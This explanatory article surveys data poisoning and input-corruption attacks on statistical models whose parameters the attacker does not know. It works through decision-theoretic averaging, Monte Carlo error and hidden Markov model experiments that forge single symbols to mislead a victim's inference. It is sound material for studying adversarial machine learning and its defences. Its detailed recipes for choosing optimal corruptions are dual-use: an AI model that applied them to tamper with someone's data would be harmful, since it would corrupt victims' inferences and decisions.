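# Data poisoning when the attacker does not know the victim's model parameters

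## The attacker's problem when the parameters are unknown

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data used to fit a statistical or machine-learning model. An analyst usually chooses the model's form beforehand, such as a straight line or a neural network with a certain number of layers. A fitting procedure then computes the model's parameters from the data, such as the slope of the line or the weights of the network. An attacker who can change the data can therefore change the parameters, and with them the model's later predictions. The victim is the person or system whose model goes wrong. The study of such attacks and of defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a simple filter.

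Much of the theory assumes that the attacker has complete knowledge of the victim's model, which is convenient but often false. Caballero, Camacho and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Hidden-Markov-Model Inferences by Corrupting Batch Data*, argue that an attacker can find out fairly easily what class of algorithm a victim uses, but that the exact parameter values are much harder to get. Without those values, the attacker cannot compute what a given corruption will do. They can, however, assign probabilities to the plausible parameter values and look for the corruption that does best on average. The usefulness of that average depends on the attacker's beliefs about the parameters and on how accurately they can compute the average.

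### Corrupting data before fitting and after it

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, separates attacks on the training stage, when a model learns, from attacks on the deployment stage, when the finished model processes new data. Poisoning is a training-stage attack. Its deployment-stage counterpart is input corruption, which most of the literature calls evasion, where the attacker alters the model's input but not the model itself. For example, a spammer can poison a filter by feeding misleading messages into the mail it learns from, or corrupt an input by rewording a message so that the finished filter lets it through.

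An attacker who corrupts inputs passes a change $z$ through a model whose parameters $\theta$ are fixed, whereas poisoning changes the parameters themselves, so $\theta$ becomes a function $\hat\theta(z)$. The poisoner therefore has to solve one optimisation problem with another inside it, choosing the data that will do the most damage after the victim has chosen the parameters that fit those data best. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives this two-level form as the typical one for poisoning with full knowledge. The final parameters do not exist yet when the attacker plans the poisoning, so "not knowing the parameters" here means not knowing what will determine them, such as the rest of the training data, the settings of the fitting procedure and its random starting point.

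Some of the main studies of attackers who don't know the model's parameters are about input corruption, though their terminology can obscure this. Caballero, Camacho and colleagues study hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence of observations produced by a changing hidden state (for instance, the words of a sentence as produced by its parts of speech). Their charts count "poisoned observations", but their attacker alters the sequence that a finished model reads, and they explicitly set aside the problem of learning the model from data. In *Indiscriminate Disruption of Conditional Inference on Multivariate Gaussians*, Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues (2024) study models in which several quantities jointly follow a bell curve and the victim infers the unobserved ones from the observed ones. They classify their attacks as evasion.

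*Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) and its successor, *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026), study poisoning itself. In both, the attacker removes or duplicates the records from which a victim draws conclusions, but knows the model fully. This group has therefore studied unknown parameters mostly for input corruption, and training-data poisoning mostly for known models. The attacker's decision problem carries over easily from input corruption to poisoning, but poisoning probably takes more computation. To test a corrupted input against one more candidate model, the attacker runs that model once, whereas to test a poisoned dataset they generally have to fit the model again.

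(The two kinds of attack can also merge. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) studies models that go on adjusting themselves to the inputs they receive in use, so that a corrupted input is at the same time a piece of corrupted training data.)

### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Biggio and Roli break the attacker's knowledge into four components: the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the objective it minimises, and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A grey-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, but not the training data or the parameters. A black-box attacker starts with almost nothing and learns by querying the system and observing its outputs. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker has some knowledge, because anyone who knows that a system tells animals apart also knows that it was trained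 on pictures of animals.

Vassilev and colleagues draw the lines in much the same way, and one of their examples of a grey-box attacker is exactly the case at issue here, someone who knows the architecture but not the parameters. Usage elsewhere is loose enough that a reader has to check each paper's definition:

- *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) is strict. Its white-box attacker knows the data, the architecture, the settings and the parameter values at every step of training.
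- In *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), a white-box attacker needs only the architecture and the distribution of the data.
- *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) applies "black-box" to attackers with partial knowledge, for example someone who has the right architecture but the wrong learning rate. Most other authors would call that grey-box.

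Attackers traditionally use a surrogate model. The attacker collects data from a similar source, trains a surrogate for the victim's model, designs the attack against it and hopes that the attack transfers to the victim. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) adds the opposite case, in which the training data are public and the attacker has to guess the algorithm. In both cases, an attacker with one surrogate relies on a single guess about the victim. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), on recommender systems, reports that poison designed against one surrogate overfits to it, and calls relying on its transfer to other victims "precarious".

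### An early attack on a known model

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov studied an attacker with full knowledge. A support vector machine separates two classes of points by the boundary with the widest margin on either side, and only the training points on or inside that margin determine the boundary. They asked where an attacker should place one additional training point, with a label of the attacker's choosing, to do the most harm. Their attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data. For a support vector machine, this amounts to knowing the parameters, since the attacker can repeat the victim's training and get the same boundary.

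The attacker draws a separate validation set of $m$ points $x_k$ with labels $y_k$ (each $+1$ or $-1$) and chooses the position $x_c$ of the poison point to maximise

$$L(x_c) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\bigr),$$

where $f_{x_c}$ is the classifier that results from training with the poison point included. Each term is zero if the classifier gets the point right with room to spare, and grows as the point slides towards the wrong side. The difficulty is that every movement of $x_c$ changes the trained classifier. The authors get round it with a property of support vector machines: as long as no training point changes its role (outside the margin, on it, or violating it), the trained solution shifts smoothly as the poison point moves, and a formula gives the rate. So the algorithm starts from a copy of an ordinary point with its label flipped, takes a small step in the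 direction that raises $L$ fastest, retrains, and repeats until the gain becomes negligible.

Experiments with this attack used pairs of handwritten digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, 4 against 0) and 100 training images. In the runs shown, one poison image raised the error rate from between 2 and 5 percent to between 15 and 20 percent, well above the rate from flipping the label alone. The optimised images look like blends of the two digits. For example, the bottom of the 7 straightens until it resembles a 1.

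Biggio, Nelson and Laskov call knowledge of the training data "generally, an unrealistic assumption", but defend assuming it because it allows a worst-case analysis. Fourteen years later, Naveiro and colleagues defend white-box attacks in the same way, as the natural benchmark for an informed attacker. This defence is sound, but a worst-case analysis does not estimate how much an attacker loses by not knowing $f$, or give such an attacker a method.

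### Averaging over what the attacker does not know

The method comes from decision theory. Let $u(z, \theta)$ be the attacker's utility, that is, gain minus cost, from corruption $z$ if the victim's parameters are $\theta$. The attacker expresses their beliefs about $\theta$ as a probability distribution, the prior, and solves

$$\max_{z} \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(z, \theta)\bigr],$$

where the expectation runs over the prior. In words: score each possible corruption by its average utility over all the models the victim might have, weighted by their probability, and take the best.

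The attacker averages utility over the possible parameters, not the parameters themselves. Suppose an attack works only if it lands within one unit of an unknown threshold, which is either 0 or 10 with equal probability. The average threshold is 5, but an attack aimed at 5 always fails, while one aimed at 0 works half the time. Planning against the average parameters is safe only if utility is linear in them. It isn't linear in a hidden Markov model, because the victim's conclusions come from long products of unknown probabilities.

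The parameters are often only part of what the attacker doesn't know. In the hidden Markov study, an attempt to replace an observation may fail, leaving the original value in place. The attacker describes uncertainty about the model's probabilities with Dirichlet distributions (a standard way to express uncertainty about probabilities that sum to one), and separately assigns a probability that each attempted change succeeds. If $\rho$ is the pattern of successes and failures, the objective becomes $\mathbb{E}[u(z, \theta, \rho)]$, averaged over both $\theta$ and $\rho$.

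The attacker is uncertain about both the victim's parameters $\theta$ and whether each change will succeed. The two uncertainties enter the formula in the same way, but they differ in kind. Uncertainty about the parameters is epistemic, because the attacker could reduce it with a stolen file or a few informative queries. Uncertainty about success is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance, and it would remain even if the attacker had a perfect copy of the model. Within one attack, a wrong belief about $\theta$ affects every change at once, because all the changes are made against the same model, whereas individual changes may succeed or fail independently.

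With a handful of candidate models the attacker can compute the expectation by hand. With continuous parameters there are infinitely many, and usually no formula. The standard remedy is to sample. The attacker draws $N$ scenarios, each a complete version of everything unknown (one set of parameters $\theta_j$ and one pattern of successes $\rho_j$), and replaces the expectation by

$$\hat U_N(z) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} u(z, \theta_j, \rho_j).$$

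Once the scenarios are fixed, $\hat U_N$ is deterministic, and the attacker can maximise it with any suitable optimisation method. This approach is called sample average approximation. Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues use it for their Gaussian models and note that, by the law of large numbers, the approximate objective approaches the true one as the number of samples grows.

### Three candidate models and two attacks

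An invented example shows the effect of the averaging. The attacker believes the victim has one of three models and can choose between two attacks.

| Victim's model | Probability | Utility of attack A | Utility of attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Model 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

An attacker who plans only for the most likely model, Model 1, picks attack A, which has an expected utility of $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.42$. An attacker who averages utility over all the models picks attack B, which yields 0.5 whichever model the victim uses. A does worse on average because there is a 60% chance that the victim's model is not Model 1, and A then yields only 0.1. An attacker who trains a surrogate on similar data and treats it as the victim's true model makes the same mistake.

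Now let the attacker learn the model before choosing. With probability 0.4 it is Model 1, and they use A for 0.9. Otherwise they use B for 0.5. Before they find out which, this is worth $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.66$. Knowing the model is therefore worth $0.66 - 0.50 = 0.16$ to the attacker. In general the figure is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_z u(z,\theta)\Bigr] - \max_z \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(z,\theta)\bigr],$$

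which decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information. It is never negative, and it is the most that an attacker should pay, in units of utility, for a look at the parameters.

The entire 0.16 comes from the best attack being different for different models. Distinguishing Model 2 from Model 3 doesn't help the attacker, because B is the best choice against both. If one attack were best against every plausible model, knowing the parameters wouldn't help the attacker, and keeping them secret wouldn't protect the victim. Partial knowledge can also help. Suppose the attacker has a test for Model 1 that is right 80 percent of the time, whichever model the victim has. Choosing A after a positive result and B after a negative one yields an expected 0.58, a gain half as large as certainty would give.

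By the same arithmetic, a victim that hides its parameters reduces the attacker's damage from 0.66 to 0.50, or by about a quarter. Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues suggest that concealing the parameters may be a defence in its own right. Adversarial risk analysis, which models the opponent's decision problem to predict the opponent's choice, gives a defender a way to use the attacker's uncertainty. In an experiment, *FedPoisonTTP* also finds that its attack does more damage with access to the parameters than with a surrogate, though the surrogate version still works. A white-box security test measures the damage done by an attacker who knows the parameters, so it would report 0.9 for a victim with Model 1, while the grey-box attacker who averages gets 0.5.

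The chance that a change fails can reverse the ranking. Suppose A succeeds 90 percent of the time and B 70 percent, and a failed change has zero utility. A's expected utility is then $0.9 \times 0.42 = 0.378$ and B's is $0.7 \times 0.50 = 0.35$, so A ranks higher even though the attacker's beliefs about the models haven't changed.

The attacker's choice also depends on the prior. If the attacker gives Model 1 a probability $p$, attack A has an expected utility of $0.1 + 0.8p$, which exceeds 0.5 when $p$ exceeds one half. An attacker who wrongly sets $p$ to 0.55 will choose A, and drawing more samples from that prior will not reveal the mistake.

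### Monte Carlo error and near ties

Sampling adds Monte Carlo error, the difference between the sample average and the true expectation that arises because the sampled scenarios are not perfectly representative. Its typical size is the standard deviation of the utility across scenarios divided by $\sqrt{N}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many scenarios. In the example with three models (and no failures), the utility of A has a standard deviation of about 0.39. With 25 scenarios the typical error is 0.39/5, or about 0.08, which is as large as B's advantage over A. In about 15 percent of attempts, an attacker who samples 25 models will draw Model 1 at least 13 times and therefore choose A, the worse attack. With 100 scenarios the risk of that mistake falls to about 2 percent.

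A gap of 0.08 is wide, however. An attack C that yields 0.8 against Model 1 and 0.3 against the other two has an expected utility of $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.50$, the same as B's, so only chance determines which of the two has the higher average in a sample. Real problems have thousands of candidate attacks or more, and many differ by a single altered observation, so small gaps are to be expected. Caballero, Camacho and colleagues warn that when attacks have nearly equal expected utilities, Monte Carlo error may obscure the difference between the best attack and inferior ones. Attacks are in a near tie when their expected utilities differ by no more than the error in the averages.

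A near tie may matter little to the attacker, because choosing the wrong attack loses only the small difference in average utility. If the utilities already account for the attacker's attitude to risk, B and C are equally good and either choice loses nothing. The choice matters more to the victim, since B does moderate harm under every model, while C does severe harm to a victim with Model 1. A defender also cannot predict the attack from the averages alone. When an attacker compares many attacks using noisy averages, the one with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate was raised by noise, so its utility is overestimated on average. An attacker who weighs that estimate against the risk of discovery may go ahead with an attack that isn't worth it.

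Sampling more scenarios reduces the Monte Carlo error but does not correct errors in the attacker's prior. Shifting the probability of Model 1 by two percentage points changes the gap in expected utility between B and C by 0.01, which is the typical Monte Carlo error with 600 scenarios. If the attacker's prior is off by two points, using more than 600 scenarios only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong gap. Choosing between attacks with nearly equal expected utilities therefore requires both enough scenarios to distinguish them and a prior accurate enough to make the difference meaningful.

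## A small hidden Markov model in which every attack can be tried

Averaging over possible models is easiest to judge in a problem small enough for the attacker to score every available attack. Because the search covers every attack, a poor choice must come from the attacker's beliefs or from Monte Carlo error. Caballero, Camacho and colleagues ran such an experiment on a hidden Markov model with three states, six symbols and sequences of five observations.

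### Inferring hidden states from the symbols they produce

A hidden Markov model describes a process whose state cannot be observed directly. At each step the process moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and then emits a visible symbol, with probabilities that depend only on the new state. The model's parameters are the probabilities $\pi_i$ of starting in state $i$, the transition probabilities $a_{ij}$ from state $i$ to state $j$, and the emission probabilities $b_i(k)$ of emitting symbol $k$ in state $i$.

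*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains the model with a puzzle by Jason Eisner. A climatologist in the year 2799 has no weather records for one summer in Baltimore, only a diary that lists how many ice creams its author ate each day. The hidden state is the weather, hot or cold, and the symbol is the number of ice creams, from 1 to 3. The first day is hot with probability 0.8. Each later day is hot with probability 0.6 if the day before was hot and 0.5 if it was cold. The diary's author eats 1, 2 or 3 ice creams with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 on hot days, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on cold days.

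Suppose the diary reads 3, 1, 3. The climatologist can ask several things about it.

Filtering asks how likely each state is at some time, given the symbols up to that time. The forward algorithm answers this by carrying along a number $\alpha_t(j)$, the joint probability of the first $t$ symbols and of being in state $j$ at time $t$:

$$\alpha_t(j) = b_j(x_t) \sum_i \alpha_{t-1}(i)\, a_{ij}.$$

On day 1 this is $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$ for hot and $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$ for cold. The formula then gives 0.0404 for hot and 0.069 for cold on day 2, so the probability that day 2 was hot is $0.0404/(0.0404+0.069)$, or 0.37.

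Smoothing computes the same probability but also uses the later symbols. A second pass, backwards from the end of the sequence, computes the probability of the later symbols given each state, which is 0.28 if day 2 was hot and 0.25 if it was cold. Multiplying the forward numbers by these and rescaling raises the probability that day 2 was hot to 0.40, because the three ice creams on day 3 are slight evidence of a hot day 2.

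Decoding looks for the single most probable sequence of states. The Viterbi algorithm works like the forward algorithm but keeps the largest term in place of the sum, and records which predecessor supplied it. For this diary the answer is hot, cold, hot, whose joint probability with the symbols is 0.0128, against 0.0092 for three hot days. (The book's text gives three hot days as the answer, but its own numbers favour the other sequence.)

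All these answers depend on the symbols being genuine. An attacker who changes the middle entry from 1 to 3 raises the smoothed probability that day 2 was hot from 0.40 to 0.87.

### The attacker's options, beliefs and costs

In the attack problem of Caballero, Camacho and colleagues, the attacker sees the whole true sequence $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ before the victim does. For each time step they choose one symbol $k_t$ to put there, which may be the symbol already in place. Each replacement succeeds with probability $\lambda$, so the victim reads

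$$y_t = \rho_t k_t + (1 - \rho_t)\, x_t,$$

where $\rho_t$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure (a Bernoulli variable, in other words a weighted coin flip). In the general version $\lambda$ may depend on which symbol the attacker inserts, but not on when. The victim then runs the standard algorithms on $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ without suspecting anything.

The attacker knows the number of states and symbols. Their prior consists of one Dirichlet distribution for $\pi$, one for each state's transition probabilities, and one for each state's emission probabilities. Each distribution has a mean, which is the attacker's best guess at the probabilities, and a precision $\kappa$, which works roughly like the number of past observations behind that guess. A probability with mean $m$ has a prior standard deviation of $\sqrt{m(1-m)/(\kappa+1)}$. For a mean of 0.3, this is about 0.005 when $\kappa$ is 10,000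 and about 0.05 when $\kappa$ is 100.

The attacker solves

$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, w_1 f_1(z, \theta, \rho) - w_2 f_2(z) \,\bigr],$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the model's probabilities, $f_1$ measures the effect on the victim's inference, and $f_2$ counts the symbols the attacker tries to change. Failed attempts cost as much as successful ones. The cost term mostly represents the risk of discovery, and a plain count is a crude measure of that, since a glaring substitution costs no more than an inconspicuous one. The authors allow for other cost functions but use the count.

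An earlier paper, *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016), studied an attacker who nudges the starting values of a time-series forecast to move the forecast towards a desired outcome. The forecaster uses a fixed linear model that the attacker knows, so the attacker can calculate the best attack directly, without taking an expectation over models.

### Four goals

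The effect $f_1$ depends on what the attacker wants. In state attraction, the attacker wants the victim to believe that the process was in state $i'$ at time $t'$, so $f_1$ is the smoothed (or, at the final step, filtered) probability of that state. In state repulsion, $f_1$ is the negative of this probability. The attacker might be a person whose position is the hidden state and who wants the victim to look elsewhere.

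*Privacy-Preserving Spectrum Data Obfuscation in Next-Generation Spectrum Coexistence Systems* (2026) describes a radio-band user with a similar motive. At each step this user discloses a set of possible states that includes the true one. The recipient runs a filter on the assumption that the user picks at random among all such sets. The user can mislead the filter by picking systematically, which makes the recipient's emission probabilities wrong even though every disclosure is true.

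Distribution disruption has no target state. The attacker wants the victim's beliefs at time $t'$ to end up as far as possible from what they would have been with clean data. The authors measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$f_1 = \sum_i \hat\gamma_i \log \frac{\hat\gamma_i}{\gamma_i},$$

where $\hat\gamma_i$ is the probability of state $i$ given the clean sequence and $\gamma_i$ its probability given the corrupted one. The divergence is largest when the corrupted data all but rule out a state that the clean data made likely. It has no upper limit, unlike a probability.

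Path attraction is an attack on decoding in which the attacker wants the Viterbi algorithm to return a chosen sequence of states. Caballero, Camacho and colleagues maximise a proxy for the chance of this, $f_1$, which sums the Viterbi probabilities of the desired states. Each is the probability of the best path ending in the desired state at that time. These probabilities shrink as the sequence gets longer, which would make the later states count for almost nothing, so the authors suggest dividing each by the total over all states at that time. They acknowledge that raising $f_1$ does not guarantee that the victim's algorithm will output the desired path. Koch (2024), in *Metaheuristics for White-box Path Attraction Attacks in Hidden Markov Models*, worked on the same goal with the parameters known and measured the shifts in the Viterbi output itself.

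### Scoring every attack on every scenario

The forward and Viterbi algorithms are fast because they process a given sequence one step at a time. The attacker is choosing the sequence, and the value of changing one symbol depends on which others they change. Caballero, Camacho and colleagues could not say whether a similar shortcut exists for the attacker. For small problems they therefore use complete Monte Carlo enumeration:

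1. Draw a scenario: one full set of model probabilities from the Dirichlet distributions, and a success or failure for every possible replacement.
2. If the goal is distribution disruption, run the victim's inference on the clean sequence under the sampled model, to get the beliefs that the attacker wants to disturb.
3. For every possible attack, work out which sequence the victim would read in this scenario, run the victim's inference on it, and record the attacker's utility.
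4. Repeat for $N$ scenarios, average the recorded utilities of each attack, and choose the attack with the highest average.

With enough scenarios, this finds the best attack given the attacker's beliefs, so it serves as the benchmark for the paper's other methods. The attacker tests every attack on the same scenarios (common random numbers), so much of the sampling noise cancels when comparing them.

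With six symbols and five time steps, there are $6^5 = 7{,}776$ possible sequences, including the one that changes nothing. The study used 10,000 sampled scenarios, so each goal and level of uncertainty required nearly 78 million runs of the victim's inference. The reported time for a problem with given weights was generally 30 to 55 minutes on a computing cluster. Because the cost of each attack is known, an attacker who has the average effect of every attack can combine the two using any $w_1$ and $w_2$ without sampling again.

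Each additional time step multiplies the number of sequences by six. Ten steps would give about 60 million, so larger instances required search methods.

### What one altered symbol can do

The victim's true model in the experiment has starting probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its transition probabilities are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0.05 & 0.10 \\ 0.05 & 0.90 & 0.05 \\ 0.50 & 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

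where row $i$ holds the probabilities of moving out of state $i$. The emission probabilities, $B$, are as follows:

| Symbol | In state 1 | In state 2 | In state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.699 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.299 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The true sequence is 5, 4, 6, 4, 5. Given this sequence, the smoothed probabilities of the three states at the third step are 0.0002, 0.946 and 0.054, so the victim concludes that the process was almost certainly in state 2 at that step.

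For three of the goals, the attacker wants the victim, at that third step, to believe in state 1 (attraction), to disbelieve in state 2 (repulsion), or to have the wrong beliefs (disruption). For path attraction, the attacker wants the victim to decode the states as 3, 1, 1, 1, 3, whereas the clean data decode to state 2 at every step.

The experiments use two levels of uncertainty. The low level has a Dirichlet precision of 10,000 and a success probability of 0.95, and the high level has a precision of 100 and a success probability of 0.75. At both levels, the mean of the attacker's prior equals the victim's true model.

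Caballero, Camacho and colleagues found that when the attacker's uncertainty was low, changing a single symbol could move the victim's belief in state 1 from about 0 to 0.8, or the belief in state 2 from about 0.95 to 0.1. If the attacker replaces the 6 in the middle with a 1, the matrices give smoothed probabilities of 0.82, 0.04 and 0.14 for states 1, 2 and 3. Allowing for the 5 percent of attempts that fail, the victim's average belief is 0.78 in state 1 and 0.08 in state 2, so the same substitution achieves both goals and matches the reported figures.

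The attack works because two entries in $B$ are very small. State 1 emits symbol 6 with a probability of only 0.001, and state 2 emits symbol 1 with the same probability. The original 6 therefore practically excludes state 1, while the forged 1 is 699 times as likely under state 1 as under state 2. The neighbouring symbols favour state 2 by about 31 to 1, which is too little to outweigh the forged symbol. If the attacker instead inserts a 3, which every state emits equally often, the probability of state 1 rises only to 0.03. No other single change raises it further, so only one of the 25 available changes makes state 1 the more likely state. A model with less extreme emission probabilities would be harder to attack by changing one symbol.

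The paper also plots the effect of all 7,776 sequences by the number of changed symbols. Effective attacks with few changes were "the exception, not the rule". Attacks with many changes had better median results, but their results varied widely. Eighty percent of the possible sequences differ from the original in four or five places, and an attacker who picks one of these blindly may achieve little. Disruption and path attraction needed more changes than the two state goals, though often not all five. The attacker can make the victim decode exactly 3, 1, 1, 1, 3 by writing 6, 1, 1, 1, 6, which replaces every symbol.

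Under the true model, the single forged 1 makes the corrupted sequence about eight times less probable than the original. That is unusual but not implausible for one sequence among thousands, and the victim in this experiment has no defences that would detect it anyway. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) presents a hidden Markov model that resists outliers, extreme values that would otherwise distort its estimates and lead it to add spurious states. This protects against a different problem, because a forged 1 is not extreme in itself. State 1 emits that symbol 70 percent of the time.

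### Why the attacker's choice moves in steps

Caballero, Camacho and colleagues varied the ratio $w_1/w_2$, which expresses how much the attacker cares about the effect relative to the cost. When the ratio is near zero, the attacker does not change the data. As it rises, the damage to the victim increases in jumps, staying constant over a range of ratios between them.

This happens because the attacker has a finite list of attacks. Dividing the expected utility by $w_2$ gives $r\,\bar f_1(z) - n(z)$, where $r$ is the ratio, $\bar f_1(z)$ is the average effect of attack $z$ and $n(z)$ is the number of symbols it changes. For each attack, this is a straight line in $r$, and the attacker always picks the attack whose line is highest. As $r$ increases, that choice stays the same until a steeper line crosses the current one. At the crossing, the two attacks have the same expected utility.

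For state attraction, the matrices determine the crossing points. The following figures use the true parameter values and a success probability of 0.95, which is close to the low-uncertainty condition.

| Symbols changed | Best sequence to write | Victim's average belief in state 1 | Worth it once $w_1/w_2$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 4, 6, 4, 5 | 0.0002 | – |
| 1 | 5, 4, 1, 4, 5 | 0.783 | 1.3 |
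| 2 | 5, 4, 1, 1, 5 | 0.906 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 5, 1, 1, 1, 5 | 0.938 | 31.7 |

The second change adds 0.123 to the victim's belief, so it is worth making once the ratio exceeds $1/0.123$, or 8.1. A fourth change would add too little to be worth making at any tested ratio, up to 50. This fits the experiment, in which the attacker perturbed the data most heavily at ratios of about 30 and above. For path attraction, the heaviest perturbation reportedly begins above a ratio of 3, but the two ratios are not comparable because one multiplies a probability and the other multiplies a sum of rescaled Viterbi probabilities.

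At a ratio of 1.3, forging the middle symbol and doing nothing give the attacker almost the same utility, but the victim's belief in state 1 is 0.0002 in one case and 0.78 on average in the other. Predicting the harm therefore requires knowing the attacker's weights quite precisely. Monte Carlo error matters much less. With 10,000 shared scenarios, it typically shifts the crossing points by less than 1 percent, so it affects the outcome only if the attacker's weights lie almost exactly on one of them.

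(Some attacks never come out on top. If a second change did little by itself but a third did a great deal, the attacker would go straight from one change to three, and no choice of weights would make the best two-change attack optimal.)

### How far the experiment tests ignorance of the parameters

The paper stresses that its attacks did severe damage even though the attacker did not know the true model. In this design, however, not knowing the parameters is a mild handicap.

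The first reason is that the prior has the right mean. An attacker who learned about the victim from similar but not identical data would be wrong in some direction. The experiment includes attackers who are unsure of the victim's parameters, but none who are wrong about them on average.

For the two state goals, the expected value of perfect information is also close to zero when the attacker changes one symbol. Replacing the middle symbol with a 1 is the best single change in almost every model that either prior would produce, because it only requires that symbol 1 be common in state 1 and rare in state 2. The exact parameters matter more for the choice of a second symbol. Changing the third and fourth symbols gives an average belief of 0.906, and changing the second and third gives 0.901. Modest shifts in the transition probabilities would reverse that order, but the wrong choice would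 lose the attacker only about half a percentage point.

Caballero, Camacho and colleagues measured the results on the true model alone, with only the success of each change left to chance. They did not measure how the chosen attack performs against other models the victim might plausibly have had, which an attacker would also want to know. Because every measurement uses the true model, the measured effect of a given attack cannot depend on the Dirichlet precision, which influences only which attack the attacker chooses.

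This helps with another difficulty, which is that the high-uncertainty condition lowers both the precision and the success probability. In the paper's experiments, high uncertainty generally left the attacker with a worse outcome, even at the heaviest perturbation. For a fixed attack, that loss comes entirely from failed changes. Forging the middle symbol produces an average belief in state 1 of 0.78 when changes succeed 95 percent of the time and 0.62 when they succeed 75 percent of the time, whatever the attacker believes about the parameters. The path-attraction sequence 6, 1, 1, 1, 6 works exactly only if all five changes succeed, and the probability of that falls from 0.77 to 0.24 between the same two success rates. The plots that score every possible sequence also compare two success probabilities, not two levels of attacker knowledge.

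Uncertainty about the parameters should matter most when the goal is distribution disruption, even if the attacker's mean is correct. In the true model, state 2 emits symbol 1 with probability 0.001. With a precision of 100, the attacker's average for that entry is also 0.001, but the entry is below 0.00001 in about half of the sampled models and above 0.01 in about one in forty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on the logarithm of this probability, and the negative logarithm is 6.9 in the true model but averages 15.0 over the prior. The attacker therefore expects a divergence of around 10 from successfully forging the middle symbol, when the true figure is 3.0, and may accept a risk of discovery that the real effect does not justify. With a precision of 10,000, the distortion nearly disappears.

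Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues point out that, in their Gaussian models, an attacker whose beliefs match the victim's model in expectation can still face a different problem from one who knows the model, and choose a visibly different attack. Caballero, Camacho and colleagues later varied precision and success probability separately on a larger hidden Markov model. Success probability affected the two state goals more than precision did, while precision had the greater effect on distribution disruption.

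## Larger hidden Markov models, where attacks must be searched for

With 30 possible symbols and 30 time steps, an attacker can write about $2 \times 10^{44}$ sequences, too many to score. For models of this size, Caballero, Camacho and colleagues propose three methods that examine only a tiny fraction of the attacks and are not guaranteed to find the best one.

In larger models, the attacker must search for a good attack as well as solve the averaging problem. An attacker who knows the parameters mainly faces the search, and Koch addressed that case with general-purpose methods (genetic algorithms, simulated annealing and tabu search). An attacker who doesn't know them can fail either by never finding a good attack or by finding one and misjudging it because of Monte Carlo error. Most of the poor results on larger models seem to come from failing to find a good attack.

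### Trying random attacks and keeping improvements

The simplest method is random-greedy enumeration. The attacker draws an attack at random and estimates its expected utility from sampled scenarios. They then draw another, keep the better of the two, and continue until new draws bring no improvement.

This works badly when changes are heavily penalized. If the attacker fills each of 30 positions with a symbol chosen at random from 30, the average attack alters 29 observations. The chance of altering three or fewer is below one in $10^{36}$, so the attacker will practically never draw the sparse attacks that do the most damage per change.

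### A neural network that predicts an attack's utility

Ranking and selection is the statistical problem of picking the best of several options from noisy measurements. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, applies a ranking-and-selection method to contests between a decision maker and an adversary, and reports that it outperforms a greedy search with random restarts. El-Amine notes that the method must first assess every option. This is feasible in El-Amine's largest problem, where each side has 1,001 strategies, but not with $10^{44}$ sequences.

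Caballero and colleagues get round this with a neural network that predicts the expected utility of any attack, including attacks the attacker has never tried:

1. Choose an attack. Usually this is the one the network currently rates highest, but with a small probability it is a random one.
2. Draw one scenario.
3. Run the victim's inference on the sequence that results, and compute the attacker's utility.
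4. Adjust the network's weights to bring its prediction for this attack closer to the observed utility.
5. Repeat for as long as time allows, then output the attack that the network rates highest.

Finding the highest-rated attack in step 1 is also a large search, but a faster one, because computing a rating requires neither a scenario nor any inference. The paper tests two search methods. Monte Carlo tree search builds the sequence symbol by symbol and returns more often to beginnings that led to high ratings. Simulated annealing revises one symbol at a time, almost at random at first and then with a growing preference for higher ratings.

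The network saves computation because each simulated attack also provides information about similar attacks. *Simulation Based Optimal Design* (Muller, 1998) describes a method for planning experiments that saves computation in the same way, in which the planner simulates each of many designs once and fits a smooth curve through the results. The drawback is that the fit introduces error. The networks have only two layers of between 8 and 64 neurons, and if such a network can't represent the difference between two attacks, simulating more scenarios won't help.

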